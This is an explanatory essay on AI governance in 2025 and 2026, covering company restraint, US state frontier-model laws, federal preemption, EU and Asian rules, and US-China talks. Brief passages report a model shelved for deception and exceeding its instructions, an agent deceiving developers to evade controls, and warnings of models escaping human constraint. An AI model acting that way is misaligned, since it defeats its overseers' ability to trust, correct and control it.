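OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). No law required OpenAI to hold it back, but the decision may have been partly commercial, because customers don't want a model that deceives them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

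Anthropic's restraint is easier to measure. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

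The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run waits. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a six-week delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely slowing the technology. Investors did not seem alarmed, however, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

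Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day offer absurdly small, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he compares it to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. But a company that wanted to escape the race would ask everyone to take more care than it dared to take alone, and so might a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

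Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Part 2 appeared. It proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

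Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop careful developers from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". This is almost exactly the argument from the game. But Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, their proposal would be another voluntary commitment, and each company would still do better by going fast. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, also make it hard to know what law he would support.

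### Whether restraint leads to law

Self-restraint could make binding rules more likely by showing that they are feasible. Legislators can't easily dismiss embedded evaluators as impractical once a leading company has them. Amodei proposed them in an essay in September, the White House accord encouraged similar steps later that month, and by early December the draft SAFE AI Act included a provision to put government evaluators inside the companies. The idea went quickly from a company's promise to a draft law, though the essay may not have been the cause, since bank supervisors already work inside banks.

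Industry support can also make legislation easier to pass. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits. It thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but that few customers would buy them while the cheaper old chemicals remained unrestricted. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year. Its rules were binding even though DuPont's motives were mixed, since the company expected to profit from the substitutes.

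Restraint can also make a law seem unnecessary. In 1993 and 1994 American senators threatened to regulate violent video games. The industry created its own ratings board, the senators let their bill drop, and no federal law has made the ratings compulsory. Scientists' restraint over recombinant DNA also helped keep Congress from acting. An AI company that shelves a deceptive model gives opponents of regulation a similar argument, because the company caught the problem without being told to.

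The effect of voluntary restraint probably depends on whether one company holds back or all of them promise to. A company that holds back alone has a strong reason to want the law to bind its rivals, and Anthropic published its legislative principles alongside its delay. When six companies make the same promises, as they did in September's accord, none is at a disadvantage, and legislators can tell voters that the industry is already acting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, told Fortune (2026) in September that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei calls Anthropic's new measures experiments, so the company could drop them if its rivals don't follow, which would be the strongest argument yet for a law.

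## Whether rules spread or erode between states and trading blocs

Governments compete for investment, so a state that regulates AI alone may lose developers to other states. This gives every state a reason to wait for the others. But companies may also prefer to follow one large market's rules everywhere, and then a single government can in effect regulate AI for many others. Whether every leading country will impose binding rules on its developers depends partly on which of these happens more.

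### How one market's rule spreads

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described what he called the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers met the limits because they needed to keep selling in California, and other states later copied the rules. The law professor Anu Bradford argued that the European Union has a similar influence, which she called the Brussels effect. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, her cases include competition policy, environmental standards, data protection and online hate speech.

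A rule can spread because companies change the products they sell abroad (a de facto effect) or because foreign governments copy the law (a de jure effect). Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, listed five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- the market is large;
- its rule is stricter than rules elsewhere;
- its regulators are competent enough to write workable rules;
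- customers keep buying even if the rule makes the product worse or more expensive;
- separate versions for different markets are expensive.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion in the strict market, and complying there costs $1 billion. For its other markets, it could build a separate version for $500 million, or sell the compliant version and lose $100 million from customers who dislike it. It would sell the compliant version everywhere. If the rule made the model so much worse that the loss rose to $2 billion, it would build two versions. If the strict market brought in only $1 billion, it would leave that market.

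Rules on training, testing and security should spread well. Training a second frontier model for one market would be extremely expensive, and a developer that has tested whether a model can help make biological weapons need not repeat the test for each country. Rules on features should spread less, because a developer can switch a feature off in one market. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty there.

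Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in both ways. They thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Alex Engler of Brookings, who debated Anderljung in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, expected the Brussels effect to be limited.

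### How competition weakens rules

Rules erode most easily when they govern where a company operates rather than what it sells in a market. A factory can escape a local limit on smoke by moving, but a carmaker can't escape a limit on exhaust from cars sold in a state without giup its customers there. AI developers can build data centres almost anywhere with enough power, so a rule that covered only training within a state's borders would be easy to avoid.

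In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. New York's law on frontier models similarly applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that closed its Manhattan office would still have to obey the law as long as New Yorkers used its model.

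Governments may weaken a rule even if no company would leave because of it. Officials can't easily tell whether a threat to leave is a bluff, and local businesses that find a rule expensive can lobby against it without moving.

| Condition | Developers of frontier models | Businesses using AI in everyday decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the strict market too big to leave? | Yes, for the EU and California | Irrelevant to many, because they do business in one place |
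| Are separate versions expensive? | Yes for training and testing, no for features | Often not |
| Will customers keep buying? | Probably | Some businesses would go back to deciding without AI |
| Is there a capable regulator? | Doubtful, because the offices are new | It varies, though banks and medical devices already have one |
| Can the company escape by moving? | Not if the rule covers sales | Rarely, so it lobbies instead |

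Rules may also neither spread nor erode. This happens in two of the four outcomes described in *AI regulation*. In one, countries keep separate local rules, and in the other, the internet splits into national networks.

### Three states, one template

In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) found that more populous US states adopt particular laws earlier than smaller ones. They attribute this to the fixed cost of setting up and running a regulator. For example, if a regulator cost $15 million a year and was worth $1 a year to each resident, California (about 39 million people) and New York (about 20 million) would create one, but Illinois (about 13 million) would not. If copying another state's law lowered the cost to $10 million, Illinois would create one too.

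California was the first state to pass a law on frontier models, SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then Illinois with SB 315, which Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes as modelled on the other two. Population can't fully explain this order, because Texas and Florida both have more people than New York, and Illinois acted before either of them. Democrats governed all three states that legislated.

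The three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

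| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendments on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
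| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) adds other duties. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved in them. It must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

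The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a developer-funded office in the state's financial regulator. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing an ownership statement. The developer only has to file this statement and pay its share of the office's costs, and the office does not judge whether the model is safe, so the requirement is only a little like licensing.

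The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* went furthest by requiring audits. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own plan, not whether the model is safe. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as boat owners paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838, though the Illinois rules against conflicts of interest are much better.

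None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety or lets the state block a release. They also have two gaps. First, smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones, so a start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could ignore the reporting deadline without a fine. Second, a "critical safety incident" generally requires an injury or a catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count. Some of the intrusions that alarmed Congress in 2026 might not have qualified as critical safety incidents.

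The penalties are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the penalties cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

### Weaker bills, stricter laws

California and New York both weakened their legislation before it took effect. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 with yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the final law lacks. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

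New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and negotiated amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, so California's approach spread to New York by weakening a stricter bill.

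Yet the laws have become stricter from state to state. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations. Illinois adopted both changes and required audits two years earlier than California had once planned. The main exception is that New York's law lacks protection for whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), counts Illinois's anonymous reporting channel as another advance on California, but California's SB 53 already had the same channel.

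The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and report. Developers could have met the publishing requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. The bill would have created a Brussels effect in Illinois law while weakening liability, whereas SB 315 leaves existing remedies unchanged.

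### From patchwork to federal bill

Lawyers describe the same three laws in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call them "an emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Both are fair. A developer that sells nationwide can comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version of each duty. For now, that means writing one safety plan, reporting within 72 hours and hiring one auditor, but any other state could add a duty next year.

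That uncertainty gives companies a reason to want a federal law. Suppose a developer expects state laws to eventually cost it $30 million a year. A federal law that replaced them and cost $20 million a year would save the developer $10 million a year, even if it disliked every rule in the law. The developer would gain much less from a federal law that left states free to add more rules.

The car industry faced this problem in the 1960s and accepted federal exhaust limits partly to avoid different limits in every state. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California keep its own, subject to federal permission. The California effect is named after these rules, but they still depend on Congress. The arrangement lasted for decades, but in June 2025 Congress and Trump revoked permission for California's newest car rules, and California went to court.

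Congress has not yet overridden state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on their enforcement. The Senate tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The margin exaggerates opposition to preemption, since a compromise had just collapsed and even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to drop it. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

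Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for "a minimally burdensome national standard". It told the Justice Department to sue states over unconstitutional AI laws and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones within 90 days. Wilson Sonsini noted that an executive order can't void a state law, which stays in force until a court strikes it down or legislators change it. The order does not seem to have deterred the states it targeted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer.

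Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left alone those on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft would also have overridden a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

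In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day. On both points the draft was stricter than any state law. It also borrowed the states' threshold of $500 million in revenue and their figures for catastrophic risk. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested in 2022 that Californian rules might influence federal ones, as they evidently did in this draft.

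Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the bargain within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, complained that it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

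In September, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar tried to negotiate a similar exchange in the Senate. Stan reported that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and that a company could have gone to federal court to challenge an order blocking its model. They had published no text by mid-September. Still, in 15 months Cruz had gone from championing a moratorium with no federal rules to negotiating a power to block models. He needed Democratic votes to pass preemption, and Democrats now wanted more in return.

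The federal bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in force. Their Democratic sponsors had seen how the June draft fared, and their party was about to control Congress. A moratorium would also now cancel an audit requirement that Illinois has already passed, whereas in 2025 it would mostly have stopped laws that did not yet exist. The state laws are also similar, and MultiState (2025) suggested that alignment between California and New York could strengthen their laws against federal preemption.

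But companies that mainly want to escape state rules have little reason to support these bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard that leaves the patchwork of state rules in place. Trump could veto such a law, so some form of preemption will probably return to the negotiations.

California and New York may accept a federal standard in place of their own rules on reporting incidents. Under SB 315, Illinois will accept one only if it also requires comparable independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A federal law without such audits would not release developers from the Illinois requirement unless Congress explicitly overrode the state's law.

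### Europe delays and adds

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The longest list of duties covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

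An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these deadlines. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Commission had proposed the change the previous November, when the technical standards companies needed were late and European politicians were worried about competitiveness. Either reason could justify a delay, but businesses that had prepared on time gained nothing over those that had waited, and may be slower to prepare next time.

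The same EU amendment that weakened a broad set of duties also added a narrow ban on AI apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

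Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty for one violation in New York or Illinois. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will use this power. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under another recent law, the Digital Services Act, and at that pace the first fine for an AI developer would come in 2028.

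### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has still not passed the law on powerful AI models that its government promised in 2024. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets. Britain has also long advertised light regulation to investors, an approach Boris Johnson's government called "pro-innovation". Of the cases here, this looks most like a government holding back for fear of losing business, although a crowded parliamentary timetable may also have contributed.

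South Korea did pass a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it puts extra duties on high-impact uses and requires labels on some AI-generated content. It also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

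Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no penalties, so it is not binding governance. Companies are asked to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice.

### Which force has been stronger since 2024

Rules on frontier models have spread more than they have eroded. No American state had a law on these models at the end of 2024, and three do now, despite the president's opposition. The EU's duties started on time, and South Korea added its own. Congress and the British Parliament have failed to legislate, which counts against this pattern. But among these governments, only the American federal government removed a binding rule on frontier developers, when Trump revoked Biden's order.

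The rules that have spread mostly require developers to be open about safety, and California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun to publish safety plans voluntarily. The Illinois audits may change more, because an outsider will check whether each developer follows its plan.

For everyday uses of AI, broad rules have eroded while narrow ones have spread. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The EU did much the same on a larger scale. Meanwhile, Wilson Sonsini counts six US states that passed laws on AI chatbots in 2025, including Utah and Nevada as well as California.

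Whether a rule spreads or erodes probably depends on who has to comply with it. Broad duties fall on thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, which can all complain to their own legislators. Very few people will oppose a ban on apps that make fake nude images of strangers. The rules on frontier models have survived so far because they fall on a handful of rich companies that can't leave these markets and need only one safety plan to comply in all of them. Congress could still override the state rules, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

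## Rivalry between the United States and China, and binding international rules

California can regulate developers based elsewhere because they want Californian customers. The United States has much less power over Chinese developers because they have a huge market at home. Many American opponents of AI rules therefore argue that a country that regulates its own developers only helps its rival.

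1. A lead in AI will decide which country is more powerful.
2. Rules slow down the country that adopts them.
3. The rival will not adopt matching rules.
4. So no leading country will bind its own developers.

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote that Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a zero-sum game and that each would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". They did not want governments to act on this view, and proposed an international regime to prevent an arms race.

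Trump gave the American lead over China as a reason for postponing the order on frontier models in May 2026. On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none, and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. He then called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

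But Trump signed a very similar order 12 days after postponing the first one. Some companies worried that the May draft could delay their own products, so people whose real concern is commercial can also use the argument about China.

### What a lead is worth

A country with much better models could find flaws in its rival's computer systems first and use them to spy or to disable power grids. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until the rival could not catch up. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it still could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or building a bomb of its own. National power also depends on factories and electricity, where China is strong, and on how widely businesses and armies use AI.

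A lead is worth little if the leading country can't control its own models. The first premise is most plausible if AI improves itself very quickly, but that is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it. So a government that fully believes the premise has an unusually good reason to want limits that apply to both countries.

### What rules would cost the leader

How much a country loses by accepting a rule depends on the size of the lead and the type of rule. The American lead in computing power is large. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but the causes of the gap are national. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy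 for the same work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months, a 30-day wait before every American release would shorten it to five months but no further, because each later model would be delayed by the same 30 days. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would eliminate the six-month lead in five years, and one that halved the pace would do so in one year. These figures assume that China's pace stays the same, but it would probably fall somewhat because Chinese developers learn from American models.

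A binding security standard would help the United States to compete, because an American lead in training is worth much less if China can steal a model's weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale for AI developers. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the spies of a powerful state. The second premise is therefore right about strict speed limits, but mostly wrong about security rules, audits and short reviews.

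### What China already requires

China regulated generative AI while it was behind the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. Under the technical standard for these assessments, developers test the model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it is not supposed to answer. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in each file's metadata.

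Regulators can penalise companies that ignore these rules and order them to suspend a service, so the rules are binding governance. Their existence disproves the simplest form of the conclusion, since a leading country has bound its own developers during the race and accepted some delay and expense.

These rules weaken the third premise much less, because they mainly control a model's output rather than its capabilities. The 2023 measures require output to reflect "core socialist values", and most of the risks on the standard's list concern politics, discrimination, privacy or commercial wrongdoing. A model that was very good at hacking could pass if its answers about Chinese history were acceptable. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. This censorship does not make the United States safer, so an American official would not count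 it as a matching rule. But China already has a regulator that can keep a model off the market, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new institution.

Chinese officials have begun to talk about such dangers. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an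 authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay in the party journal is a better sign of official opinion than a remark by a Chinese scientist, but it is not a law. It may also have had a diplomatic purpose, as Xi was hosting Trump that month. China's State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no AI law followed in either year. A Chinese rule that made developers test models for hacking or weapons skills and let a regulator stop any model that had them would be better evidence against the third premise.

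The objection supports only a narrower conclusion. A leading country will bind its developers for its own purposes, but it may well refuse to limit its models' capabilities or the speed of its research unless its rival does the same.

### What makes arms agreements hold

Two countries in a race, like two companies, might bind themselves because each would rather both were careful than both went fast. Companies can ask a government to punish whichever of them cheats, but no authority can do that to the United States or China, so the two countries have to make cheating unattractive themselves.

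Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if its rival catches it and goes back to racing. If the chance of being caught is d, honesty is the better choice when d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G, or when d is greater than G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating. A strong shared fear of an unrestrained race can make up for imperfect inspections. If both governments fear it so much that L is four times G, catching more than a fifth is enough.

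The Cold War offers examples of both. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. That summer, they also agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect tests from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because they could not agree on inspections.

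The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. This is a clear example of the third premise. An agreement is also fragile if the country its members fear stays outside it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty banning landmines, which Russia never joined.

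Agreements are easier to reach with few parties. If each country had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, two countries would both accept it about 90% of the time, but ten would all accept it only about 60% of the time. This is promising for AI, since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, thinks a small group could agree much faster than the whole world, but that other countries would see the result as illegitimate because AI accidents could harm them too. One solution is for a small group to agree first and let others join later. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a chemical weapons accord with a pledge to work towards a worldwide ban, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

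### Where a treaty could apply

Baker identifies three places where states could apply binding controls: the uses of AI, the development of models, and the chips that developers need.

| | Example of a rule | What inspectors could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses** | No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon | Very little, since a software update could remove human control | A model that malfunctions or escapes control during a permitted use |
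| **Development** | Tests, or approval by other members, before training or release | Company records, data centres and the models | Members have to agree which models count, and keep revising the threshold |
| **Chips** | Exports only to countries that accept inspections | How many advanced chips exist and where they are | Countries that make their own chips |

A treaty on uses of AI would be the simplest to write, but a treaty on development would do more to address loss of control. A development treaty would also have to bind private companies, which treaties normally do by requiring each member to pass its own law. An international rule on frontier models would therefore probably begin with matching national laws, and the United States does not yet have a federal law on these models.

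Belfield suggests an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, both modelled on nuclear governance. The AI agency would check whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The chips agreement would stop countries without an approved system from importing advanced chips. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civil nuclear energy in return.

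The chips agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where their owners had declared. Later, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

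Bremmer and Suleyman object that AI is much easier to steal and copy than a nuclear weapon, that private companies control it, and that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. This objection is serious for any attempt to control existing models. It matters less for a treaty on future frontier models, because training those still takes enormous data centres. Belfield's plan depends on this, and he accepts that the plan would be much less persuasive if better algorithms, or spreading training over many sites, made such data centres unnecessary.

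The plan has another weakness for China. It offers access to chips as the reward for joining, but the United States has already restricted China's access and tightened the restrictions again in November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December that Huawei chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If China's chip industry catches up, the offer will be worth little, so the United States has more bargaining power now than it is likely to have later.

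### What states have agreed so far

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first legally binding treaty on the subject. The United States signed it under Biden, but China has not. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but does not require them to test frontier models. It leaves out national defence, gives each country a lot of choice over how to apply it to private companies, and has no fines.

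The United Nations has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose rules.

In mid-September 2026, Garekar wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Ten days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Garekar was too pessimistic about talks, but has so far been right about binding rules. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the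 American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could matter because they can't verify each other's tests until they agree on what a good test is. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, they agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then only "major military actions". The difference is very large in a war where armies use thousands of drones a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In 2024 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

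Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, have gone on for much longer. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. Their experts have until the end of 2028 to write a text, and the countries will decide only after that whether to make it binding.

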